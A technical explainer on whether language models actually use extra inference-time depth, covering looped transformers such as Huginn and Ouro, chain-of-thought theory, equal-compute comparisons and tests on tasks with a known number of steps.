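# Testing whether AI models use extra inference-time depth

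## Where extra depth comes from and what using it means

Inference-time depth is the number of computational steps that a language model performs one after another between receiving a prompt and giving its answer. Developers can increase it by building the model with more layers, by sending its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, or by letting it write out reasoning before it answers. Each method takes more time and electricity, and the added depth often raises scores on hard problems. But a step need not contribute to the answer. A model may reach its answer early and carry it unchanged through the remaining steps. The hardware performs the same operations either way, so those steps use just as much time and electricity.

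The difference matters to people who forecast AI progress from amounts of computation, and to people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Finding out which steps contribute requires knowing something about how the models work and deciding what "contribute" means.

### How a transformer produces a token

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model turns every token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network then works on each vector separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

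h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that reaches layer l, and F_l(h(l)) is what the layer adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them.

Because a layer adds F_l(h(l)) to h(l), it can run and have almost no effect on the rest of the model. This happens when F_l(h(l)) is tiny or changes only numbers that no later layer uses.

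The formula also shows why the number of layers limits sequential work. Layer 21 cannot start before layer 20 has finished. Within a layer, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but does not lengthen the chain of steps. Attention is subject to the same limit, because later tokens can use what layer 20 computes at an early token only from layer 21 upwards. Information never travels back down the layers, so a model with 48 layers has 48 layers' worth of consecutive steps to compute its next token, however hard the question is.

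### Layers, loops and written tokens

The simplest way to make a model deeper is to add layers. Each new layer has its own weights, the numbers learned in training, so a deeper model needs more memory and more training compute. An operator also cannot add layers later just to answer one hard question.

A looped model gains depth without adding weights by passing its state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A block of 4 layers that runs 16 times performs 64 layer executions but stores the weights of only 4 layers.

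The remaining source of extra depth is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes goes back in as input and passes through the whole stack of layers again, which is the only way a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out how much this adds by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers without writing any reasoning first can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. On long enough inputs, it can't even determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the same kind of transformer can write T tokens first,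 it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

In the proof, each written token gives the value of one gate. For the next gate, attention fetches the values of the gates that feed into it, the feed-forward network computes the result, and the model writes that result down, which resets its depth to zero.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this sort. In one, the model reads a series of shufflings of five objects and has to give their combined effect. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, no better than guessing one position out of five. To test whether written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from during training, the researchers also trained models that received the intermediate results as targets but did not feed them back in as input. Only the models that fed the steps back in solved the task well.

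This result has two limits. It shows what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether a model trained on ordinary text does so. Also, extra tokens help only if they carry intermediate results back to the bottom of the stack. A row of dots carries none, and Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote as many dots as the problem had steps did no better than when it answered directly.

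Loops and written tokens are not interchangeable either. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, since four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) showed that a looped model can solve such a problem with a number of loops proportional to the number of rounds, while a model that writes can solve it with a number of tokens proportional to the number of additions. The looped model has to be larger, because it must hold all the parallel results at once. Writing also has an advantage, because drawing tokens at random lets a model approximate certain counts whose exact value would be intractable for a looped model without randomness.

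### Two looped models: Huginn and Ouro

Looped models make the best test subjects because researchers can change their depth without changing their weights. Two of these models appear in nearly all the research. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced one of them, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters (weights).

1. Two opening layers, P, convert the prompt x into an encoded input, e = P(x).
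2. The state that the loop will work on starts as random noise, s(0).
3. A block of four layers, R, updates the state r times: s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)). At the start of every loop the model joins e to the current state, and a learned matrix compresses the pair back to normal width before the four layers run.
4. Two closing layers, C, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token, p = C(s(r)).

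The repeated use of e in the third step is called re-injection. It means the state doesn't have to preserve the whole prompt from loop to loop, and together with the random start it makes the state more likely to settle in the same place wherever it began. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained matched models of 730 million parameters with and without re-injection. In the Huginn-style design, it raised scores by 6.6 points on a collection of varied reasoning tasks but lowered them by 3.6 points on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

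Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops for each text, usually a few dozen and occasionally many more, so whoever runs the model can choose the number freely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measure depth in virtual layers, each of which is one execution of a layer. With r loops, Huginn has 2 + 4r + 2 virtual layers, which comes to 8 with one loop, 68 with 16 and 132 with 32.

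*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a simpler model with no separate opening or closing layers and no re-injection. Ouro-2.6B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, runs its entire stack of 48 layers four times, making 48 × 4 = 192 virtual layers. Training began with eight loops, but the developers cut the number to four after the loss (the measure of prediction error) spiked.

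Ouro is convenient to study because an observer can stop it after any of its four loops and read a proper prediction. This works because Zhu and colleagues applied the output matrix at the end of every loop and trained the model to predict the next token each time (they also trained a gate that can stop the loops early). Huginn's developers trained only the output of the closing layers, so its state is harder to read mid-run.

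The sources of depth also multiply when combined. One version of Ouro writes out its reasoning, and if it writes 1,000 tokens at 192 virtual layers each, it performs up to 192,000 layer executions in sequence before it answers. This total doesn't measure how many of those executions it needed.

Looping has spread beyond research prototypes, mostly with few loops. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes a small released model for agent tasks that runs its stack of layers twice. More passes brought only marginal gains and made training slower and less stable. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also chose two loops, but their Loopie models run each layer twice before the next instead of repeating the whole stack. Press reports say OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping, but the company has not confirmed this.

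### Four senses of "used"

The claim that Ouro uses its fourth loop could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

1. *Movement*: the step changes the internal state.
2. *Revision*: the step changes the intermediate prediction, that is, the word one would get by reading the state at that point.
3. *Dependence*: removing the step changes the answer or makes it less reliable.
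4. *Payoff*: the step improves results by more than the same amount of computation would have if spent elsewhere.

Idle computation is computation without dependence. One could remove it and get the same answer just as reliably.

Movement is the easiest to establish but proves the least, because a state can keep moving after further loops have stopped helping. Blayney and colleagues ran several looped models for 128 loops and measured how far each state was from the one before. Huginn's states soon came close to a fixed point, a state that a further loop leaves unchanged. The states of Ouro-1.4B, the smaller Ouro model, kept drifting. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5 percent after four loops to 64.5 percent after eight.

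*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) illustrates revision with two prompts given to Ouro-2.6B. The first asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. "Paris" was the top prediction at the end of loop 1 and of every later loop. The 48 layers of loop 4 still added to the residual stream, so there was movement but no revision of the top word. Since the output matrix can read Ouro's state after any loop, stopping at loop 3 would also have produced "Paris". The second prompt was 47 + 38. Something like "eighty" appeared from loop 2, but the answer settled in the middle layers only during loop 4. Whether the model uses its depth therefore depends on the prompt, since the same loop can leave one answer unchanged and be needed to settle another. On average, loop 4 changed the top word for about 8 percent of tokens in ordinary encyclopedia text.

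The loop can still affect the other 92 percent. A step may keep the same top word but raise its probability from 0.99 to 0.999. That change looks negligible for one token, but over 1,000 tokens drawn at random with these probabilities, it raises the chance of drawing the top word every time from about 0.004 percent to 37 percent. This is why the definition of dependence mentions reliability.

An answer can also depend on a step that doesn't revise the prediction. Suppose a model's state has three numbers: a score for "Paris", a score for "Rome", and a flag that the output matrix ignores. The state starts at (2, 1, 0). Step A sets the flag, giving (2, 1, 1). Step B adds 3 to the score for "Rome" unless the flag is set, so here it adds nothing and the answer is "Paris". The prediction is "Paris" both before and after step A, so someone reading only the intermediate predictions might well call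 the step idle. Without step A, however, step B produces (2, 4, 0), and the answer is "Rome". Step A therefore passes the tests for movement and dependence but fails the test for revision. These results don't establish whether step A has any payoff, since a model trained without it might never have learned to add 3 to the score for "Rome" in step B.

Something similar happens in Huginn. Wang and Reid asked it for the capital of the country famous for sushi and ran 16 loops. "Tokyo" became readable in the state by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable, but other tests showed that the output still depended on the later loops. When Wang and Reid weakened the re-injected input to a quarter of its strength or less during the last four loops, the model's next word changed on all eight prompts tested. In another test, they replaced the re-injected input with that of a prompt differing in one word. The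 output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the swap came as late as loop 12. Huginn's state apparently retains content for only about two loops, and the later loops keep rebuilding the answer from the input.

Wang and Reid's experiment doesn't show that Huginn needs all 16 loops, because they fed the late loops bad input rather than leaving them out. If the run had ended at loop 12, the closing layers might have received a state with "Tokyo" still in it. Benchmark scores also suggest that stopping early does little harm, at least on some tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Geiping and colleagues measured 37.7 percent with 16 loops and 38.2 percent with 32. Corrupting a loop can do harm even when leaving it out would change little, so any test of dependence has to specify what replaces the missing step.

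Payoff is the most demanding of the four, because a step can change answers and make them worse. For example, on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B scored 70.3 percent after three loops and 64.7 percent after four. This is only weak evidence that the fourth loop is harmful, since the drop is less than two questions out of 30, and the fourth loop raised the score by about a point on another set of olympiad problems.

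Even a clear improvement doesn't show that the computation was used well. Gao and colleagues argue that running a model N times during training multiplies the training compute by about N, so Ouro-2.6B should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. This seems right in principle, but simple multiplication can overestimate the compute. For Huginn with 32 loops, it gives 112 billion parameters, whereas Geiping and colleagues put the training compute near that of a 32-billion-parameter model. Simple multiplication doesn't account for the fact that Huginn's opening and closing layers run only once and that its training backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

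Whether looping appears to help can depend on which model it is compared with. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, an ordinary 28-layer model scored 12.8 percent on MATH500. A Huginn-style model without re-injection, which stored 28 layers but looped through them to run 112 virtual layers, scored 32.8 percent. An ordinary model with 112 separate layers, which uses about the same computation per token as the looped model, scored 47.6 percent. The looped model therefore scored 20 points higher than the ordinary model with the same number of stored layers, but 14.8 points lower than the one with similar computation. If memory is scarce, however, the 112-layer model may not be an option.

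The measure of performance also matters. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), discusses a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model did better on mathematical word problems, scoring 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting ordinary text. A claim of benefit is therefore incomplete without both the alternative and the measure.

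The available tests each bear on one or two of these senses.

| Test | Sense it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run more loops, layers or written tokens and track the score | Dependence, averaged over many questions | Whether the same compute would have gained more elsewhere |
| Compare models at equal cost | Payoff | Which of the steps did the work |
| Set tasks with a known number of steps | Dependence | Whether ordinary tasks need as many |
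| Measure how far the state moves at each step | Movement | Whether the movement affects the answer |
| Read out intermediate predictions with a lens, a method that turns a state into a prediction over words | Revision | Whether later steps keep an early answer in place |
| Compare easy and hard inputs | Movement or revision, depending on what one measures | Whether the extra steps on hard inputs help |
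| Skip steps or stop early inside the model | Dependence | Whether the missing step mattered, or the model only failed on a state unlike those it met in training |
| Cut the written reasoning short and ask for the answer | Dependence, for written tokens | Whether a model trained to write less would have needed the missing text |

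## Turning depth up and comparing at equal cost

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs its extra depth is to change the depth and see what happens to the score. In a looped model, any real difference in score must come from the loops, since nothing else changes. The tester doesn't have to look inside the model at all. A full test goes like this:

1. Choose several tasks of different difficulty, and fix the prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the scoring rule.
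2. Run the same weights at 1, 2, 4, 8 and more loops, going past the number used in training.
3. Plot accuracy against loops for each task separately, and mark the score that guessing would earn.
4. Find the plateau, the point after which the score moves no more than luck in the choice of questions would explain.
5. Compare the model with one that spent the same compute another way, for example on more distinct layers.

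Steps 1 to 4 test whether a model depends on the extra depth, and step 5 tests whether it benefits. The dependence test can miss a loop's effect because accuracy is an average. Suppose a fourth loop corrects 5 answers out of 100 and spoils 5 others. Accuracy stays flat even though the loop changed ten answers. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal this, but the published curves for Huginn and Ouro show only overall accuracy.

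### Huginn's curves

Geiping and colleagues scored Huginn at 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops on a range of multiple-choice tests. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of loops on GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, and stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
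|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation of a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (work out what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K, answer only | about 0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

In the first version of their paper, Geiping and colleagues wrote that Huginn needs only 8 loops to come near its peak on HellaSwag, but makes use of more on GSM8K with written reasoning and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In the table, which comes from the later version, the HellaSwag plateau comes somewhat later. Huginn makes about 83 percent of its eventual gain over guessing by 8 loops and gains another six points by 16.

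In the MMLU row, the scores at 4 and 8 loops are no better than guessing, but going from 8 to 16 loops adds six points. Someone who stopped at 8 might conclude that looping doesn't help on this test. Flat scores at the low end of a curve may only mean that the model doesn't yet have enough depth to do better than guessing.

Where the plateau falls also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one, and after 32 with 25 to 50. The near-identical ARC scores at 16 and 32 loops mentioned earlier came from prompts without examples, so they don't show that 16 loops are always enough for such questions.

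### When the model may not write

Huginn's most striking curve is on GSM8K, where Lu and colleagues instructed the model to return only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 3.11 percent with 4 loops to 4.93 percent with 32, then stayed flat, at 4.70 percent with 64 loops, 4.93 with 128 and 4.62 with 256. The test set has 1,319 questions, so from 8 loops to 256 the number of correct answers varied only between 59 and 65, a spread that chance alone could easily produce.

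With written reasoning, Huginn scored 24.87 percent under strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format, and 38.13 percent under flexible scoring, which is more forgiving about where the number appears. (Lu and colleagues list this pair under 64 loops, but Geiping and colleagues report exactly the same pair for 32, which is probably the right figure.)

This comparison gives the written solution more compute. A run of 256 loops performs 1,028 virtual layers in sequence, whereas a written solution of 100 tokens at 32 loops performs about 13,200. But 8 loops did as well as 256, so there is little reason to think that more loops would close the gap.

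The loops do help on GSM8K when Huginn writes out its reasoning. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, it solves none of the problems with one loop and about 35 percent with 32, under strict scoring, whereas the extra loops add almost nothing when it answers directly. A plausible explanation is that each written token requires only a small calculation, which the loops can manage, while a direct answer requires the model to work out every intermediate result and hold it in its state. Huginn seems bad at that. Lu and colleagues found that it answered only 19 percent of questions like (9 + 8) × 2 correctly without writing out steps, and they found little when they tried to read intermediate results from its state (covered in a later section).

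The table supports the conclusion that Huginn's loops do not replace its written reasoning on these problems. It can't establish that this is true of loops in general, because Huginn is one small model and its developers did not train it specifically to solve word problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Ouro's curves and loops beyond training

Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, and then tested it with up to eight.

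| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, HellaSwag | 68.9 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B reasoning version, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| Ouro-1.4B reasoning version, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |

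The second loop brings by far the largest gain in every case, and scores peak at or near the fourth. After that, the effect depends on the task. Four extra loops make no visible difference on HellaSwag, but they lower Ouro-2.6B's MMLU score by about two points. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems that the reasoning version solves in writing, they cut that version's score almost in half.

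One likely reason is that HellaSwag and MMLU require a single choice among given options, while a written solution takes many tokens. A loop that makes each token slightly worse would barely affect a multiple-choice score but could ruin a written solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Ouro model also writes out its solutions and lost only about five points. Someone who had looked only at HellaSwag would have concluded that loops 5 to 8 were harmless.

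### What a plateau can mean

A performance curve can plateau because the extra loops do nothing, because the model has already reached the task's maximum score, or because it wasn't trained to run that many loops.

SciQ is probably an example of a benchmark with little room for improvement. Huginn scores 92 percent at 8 loops, so the next 24 could add at most 8 points. A model's maximum score can also be well below 100 percent if the remaining questions require facts it never learned. Looping doesn't seem to help a model store more facts. When Ouro's developers had small models memorize made-up biographies, the models stored about two bits per parameter whether they looped four times or not at all.

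A simple way to check for this kind of ceiling is to supply the missing fact. On OpenBookQA, a science test that comes with a list of relevant facts, Geiping and colleagues raised Huginn's score from 38.2 to 49.2 percent by putting the relevant fact in the prompt. A shortage of loops was therefore not what had held the model back on the additional questions it got right.

Training is harder to rule out. Huginn's training averaged a little over 30 loops and Ouro's mostly used four, and both models stop improving at around those numbers or before. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, discuss a formula that another group fitted to its own looped models:

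L(T) = L∞ + Z · exp(−zT/μ)

Here L(T) is the prediction error after T loops, L∞ is the lowest error that looping can reach, μ is the average number of loops in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. The error falls quickly at first and levels off when T is about μ. If this holds generally, the plateau depends at least as much on the developers' choice of μ as on how many loops the task requires, and a model trained with more loops might have kept improving beyond that point.

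The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each loop count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoopCoder-v2* with 7-billion-parameter coding models, each trained on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, the one-loop model scored 43.0 percent, the two-loop model 64.4 percent and the three-loop model 27.6 percent. Each model was tested at the loop count it was trained with, so a mismatch between training and testing can't explain the drop at three loops.

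It doesn't follow that third loops are bad in general, because these models loop in an unusual way. To save time, they run the loops of neighboring tokens in parallel, so from the second loop onwards each token receives the previous loop's state from the token before it instead of its own. Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch stays about equally large at every loop while the benefit of looping shrinks, and they blame it for much of the decline. A conventional looped model doesn't pay this price. (The jump from 43.0 to 64.4 isn't a gain at equal cost either, since the two-loop model does roughly twice the arithmetic with the same number of weights.)

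Lack of training is an even bigger problem when people loop an ordinary model by running its state through some of the middle layers a second time with the weights frozen. The gains have been modest, which is not surprising because those layers were trained on the output of the layers below them and never on their own output. A small gain in a frozen model is therefore weak evidence about what a model trained to loop could do. Developers who want larger gains usually continue training after they add the depth. For example, the developers of Ouro-2.6B duplicated the layers of a 24-layer model to make 48, then continued training it.

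It seems fair to call the extra loops idle on a task if the model has room to improve on it, was trained at the higher loop counts, and still gives the same answer to each question just as reliably.

### The problem of finding an equal

A rising curve is evidence of dependence but not of payoff, which takes a comparison with a model of equal cost.

Geiping and colleagues trained a version of Huginn with the same number of weights but no loop. After 180 billion training tokens, Huginn solved 9.0 percent of GSM8K problems and the version without the loop solved 1.8 percent, both under strict scoring. But Huginn had used several times as much compute by then, and its developers say a precise comparison at equal compute has yet to be done.

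The Huginn results include a rough comparison at equal training compute. It uses the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the point where it had trained on 800 billion tokens, as many as Huginn. Training Huginn took about as much compute per token as training a model of that size, so the two used roughly the same total. OLMo 2 was far ahead on MMLU, with 59.5 percent against 31.4. Huginn was ahead on GSM8K with written reasoning, at 32.6 against 26.8, and on HumanEval, at 23.2 against 17.7. Huginn seems to trade knowledge for reasoning, which would make sense for a model with a ninth as many weights. But the two also trained on different data, and a mixture richer in code and mathematics could produce the same pattern.

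### The recurrence-equivalence exponent

A cleaner comparison needs models that differ only in how much they loop. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models for this purpose. Every model ran 20 layers per token, with two opening layers, two closing layers and 16 in between. In the ordinary models, the 16 middle layers were all distinct. The others ran 8 layers twice, 4 layers four times or 2 layers eight times. Models of the same width therefore did nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token, but those that looped more stored fewer weights.

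The researchers then fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the validation loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of training. E is the error that no amount of scaling would remove. N_once is the number of weights the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number of weights inside the loop, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula is a standard scaling law, in which error falls as weights and data grow, except that it multiplies N_rec by r^φ.

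A block run r times is worth r^φ distinct blocks. Running a block four times would be as good as having four distinct blocks if φ were 1, and no better than running it once if φ were 0, despite using four times the compute. Schwethelm and colleagues measured φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

| Loops | Cost, in blocks run | Worth, in distinct blocks (φ = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
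| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.60 |

The second loop adds 0.38 of a block. Loops 5 to 8 add 0.71 between them, or about 0.18 each.

Suppose an ordinary model has 20 distinct layers and a billion weights. The version with four loops stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers, or about 410 million weights, including the small matrix that re-injects the input. By the formula, its 4 looped layers count as 4 × 1.89 ≈ 7.6, so it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with (4 + 7.6)/20, or 58 percent, of the weights, which is 580 million. It takes as much compute to train as the billion-weight model.

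The result has held up fairly well so far. Models with 18 or 24 layers per token gave nearly the same exponent. Two more models, trained with about 20 times the largest budget in the main set, differed in loss by 0.061. This difference is within the range Schwethelm and colleagues saw for four loops in the smaller runs.

But φ depends on how the looped model is built and trained. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers added hyperconnections, which give the loop two parallel residual streams and let the model learn how to mix them. They didn't add hyperconnections to the ordinary models, so the comparison may somewhat favor the looped ones. φ fell to 0.38 with truncated backpropagation, in which the training signal reaches only the last loops (here, the last half). Huginn's developers also used truncated backpropagation, so Huginn's loops may be worth less than they could have been.

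The truncated models still reached lower loss than looped models trained in full, because the shortcut saved about 30 percent of the compute per token and the researchers used the saved compute to train on more text. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) adds a qualification from earlier work. At fixed compute, the shortcut helped when the number of loops was fixed, but when developers could also choose that number, fewer loops with full training worked better.

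φ measures the benefit of looping across models that were each trained with their own number of loops, so we can't use it to determine whether one of those models could skip a loop. Even if φ were 0, a model trained with four loops might spread the work that another model does in one pass over four, and removing a pass could ruin its answers.

The 0.46 figure is for predicting ordinary web text. When Schwethelm and colleagues refitted the formula to specific kinds of task, they got 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The results for mathematical word problems and simple reasoning puzzles were too noisy to give a figure. This is unfortunate because advocates of looping expect the largest benefit in reasoning, and some earlier comparisons at equal compute found that looped models caught up or pulled ahead on reasoning tasks.

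### Why SMELT finds a saving

*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, seems to conclude the opposite. Its looped models reached the same loss as ordinary ones with 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute.

The two studies differ mainly in what they held equal. In the dense models that Schwethelm and colleagues used, every token uses every weight stored in the layers, so a looped dense model must store fewer weights to match the compute of an unlooped one. Some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer weights rather than from looping itself.

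*SMELT* avoids this by using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them, so adding experts gives the model more weights with hardly any more arithmetic per token. In one pair of models, the ordinary version has 12 layers with 192 experts each. The looped version runs its middle 6 layers twice, making 18 layer executions. The researchers narrowed its residual stream from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 to offset the arithmetic of the extra 6 executions. They also raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to replace the weights lost in the narrowing. The looped model matches the ordinary one to within 3 percent in arithmetic per token, 1 percent in stored weights, and 4 percent in the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens.

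The two findings are compatible because, at equal compute, a looped model does worse if it has fewer weights and somewhat better if it has the same number.

SMELT's looped models are also narrower and deeper than the ordinary ones, so their advantage could come from the new shape rather than the repetition. The researchers partly checked this by building an ordinary model with 18 distinct layers and the same compute. Its loss was 1.954, worse than the ordinary 12-layer model's 1.945, while the looped model that ran 12 layers as 18 reached 1.926. This suggests that depth alone did not produce the gain, though each figure comes from a single training run.

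The size of the saving is uncertain. With a budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations, it was 6.8 to 10 percent, depending on how many experts were unused for each token. The 95 percent intervals ran from 1 to 22 percent. At 10^21 operations, the saving was 14.7 to 18 percent, with intervals from 8 to 28 percent. The trend suggests that looping saves more at larger budgets, but when *SMELT* extrapolates to 10^22 operations, two of its three intervals include zero.

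### Why developers stop at two

SMELT also loops only twice. In a test at equal compute, its smaller models had a loss of 1.926 with two loops, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. All three beat the ordinary model, but each added loop required a narrower model, and beyond two loops the narrowing hurt more than the extra looping helped.

The developers of Loopie and Nanbeige4.2-3B made the same choice. Gao and colleagues compared Loopie-style models, which ran each layer several times, with models that had correspondingly more distinct layers. They found that the benefit of looping dropped quickly after the second pass.

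Their main comparison uses another definition of equal cost, equal training time. Storing half as many layers freed enough memory for each processor to handle twice as much text at once. This made the hardware more efficient, and Gao and colleagues used the time saved to train a larger model. The final Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary model, but each training step took the same time. Loopie trailed for the first 600 billion tokens and led for the remaining 200 billion, so a shorter experiment would have favored the ordinary model. The comparison wasn't equal in arithmetic, but that might not matter to a company that pays for its processors by the hour.

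A third or fourth loop can still help. In Ouro, which was trained with four loops, the third added six points on MMLU. Gao and colleagues argue for two loops as the best use of a fixed training budget, but they say more may be worthwhile where compute at run time is cheap, or where a model can vary the number of loops from one input to the next.

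## Testing on tasks with a known number of steps

Accuracy curves can show that extra loops help, but not how many steps in a row a model performs, because nobody knows how many steps a typical benchmark question requires. Testers can instead write questions whose number of steps they control. Suppose each step in a problem needs the result of the previous one, and no method can solve the problem in fewer than N steps. A model that reliably answers such problems without writing anything first must have used its layers or loops to perform at least N steps in a row.

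This gives a lower bound on the depth a model uses for that task. The model may have used more, since one step can take several layers. The bound holds only if no shorter method exists, and when the argument fails, it is usually because of this assumption.

### How shortcuts break the count

Consider a chain of updates to one variable, s, which is always a single digit. At each step, multiply s by a given number, add 1 and keep only the last digit. If s starts at 7 and the multipliers are 3, 9, 5 and 2, the chain goes like this:

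1. 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, so s = 2
2. 2 × 9 + 1 = 19, so s = 9
3. 9 × 5 + 1 = 46, so s = 6
4. 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, so s = 3

The last two multipliers alone determine the answer, even though the problem appears to require four dependent steps. Multiplying by 5 and adding 1 turns every even digit into 1 and every odd digit into 6, and the final step turns both 1 and 6 into 3. A model that had learned only that chains ending in 5 and 2 give 3 would answer all such chains correctly, whether they had four steps or 100.

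The tester can block this shortcut by using only the multipliers 1, 3, 7 and 9. Each of these sends the ten digits to ten different digits, so different starting values always lead to different results and every step matters. With the multipliers 3, 9, 7 and 3, for example, a start of 7 leads to 3 and a start of 8 leads to 0.

A model can still do some of the work in parallel, because it can combine two steps without knowing s. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 9 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 27 and adding 10. If only the last digit counts, that is the same as multiplying by 7. The other two steps, with multipliers 7 and 3, amount to adding 4. A model could work out both pairs at the same time, join them into "multiply by 7 and add 4", and apply this to the starting digit: 7 × 7 + 4 = 53, which gives 3 again. This takes three rounds instead of four. A chain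 of 64 steps takes seven rounds, six to combine the steps and one to apply the result. Unless the tester can rule out this method, a correct answer to the 64-step problem is evidence of only about seven rounds of sequential work.

One way to rule it out is to restrict how information moves through the model. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) gave small models graphs and asked whether one node could be reached from another. A mask let each node attend only to its neighbors, so information could move at most one edge per layer. The looped model succeeded on longer paths than it had seen in training, while models of fixed depth barely did. Ordinary language models have no such mask, so testers need other evidence that the model went through the steps in order.

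### How far small looped models get

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small looped models on chains of invented facts. The models loop a block of four layers, and the facts involve 200 entities and 10 relations. Each question names an entity and a series of relations, like "the teacher of the neighbor of the spouse of X", and the model has to name the entity at the end without writing anything else. Following one relation is called a hop. Training moved on to questions with more hops only when a model reached 95 percent accuracy at the current number.

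Models that looped more in training learned longer chains. The limit was 13 hops with six loops and 16 with seven or eight. Those models run 24, 28 and 32 virtual layers, so each hop seems to take roughly two layers. The slow growth is also evidence against the parallel method. A model that combined steps in pairs could double the length of its chains with each extra round, but going from six loops to seven added only three hops.

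Extra loops at test time extended the range further, from 13 hops to 17 for the six-loop model and from 16 to 24 for the eight-loop model. Part of the difference arose because the eight-loop model had trained on longer chains, so Kohli and colleagues also trained models on the same chains of up to 12 hops. With extra loops at test time, the model trained with six loops then reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

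Extra loops eventually stop helping. After each loop, Kohli and colleagues measured the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The lead grew, peaked and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. They also found it hard to tell from a model's outputs when it had finished. A rule that stopped the loop once the prediction barely changed often stopped it too early, while the prediction was still uncertain.

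These results depend on details of training. When the researchers trained the same five-loop model five times from ordinary random weights, instead of starting with some of them set to zero, only some runs solved longer chains with extra loops.

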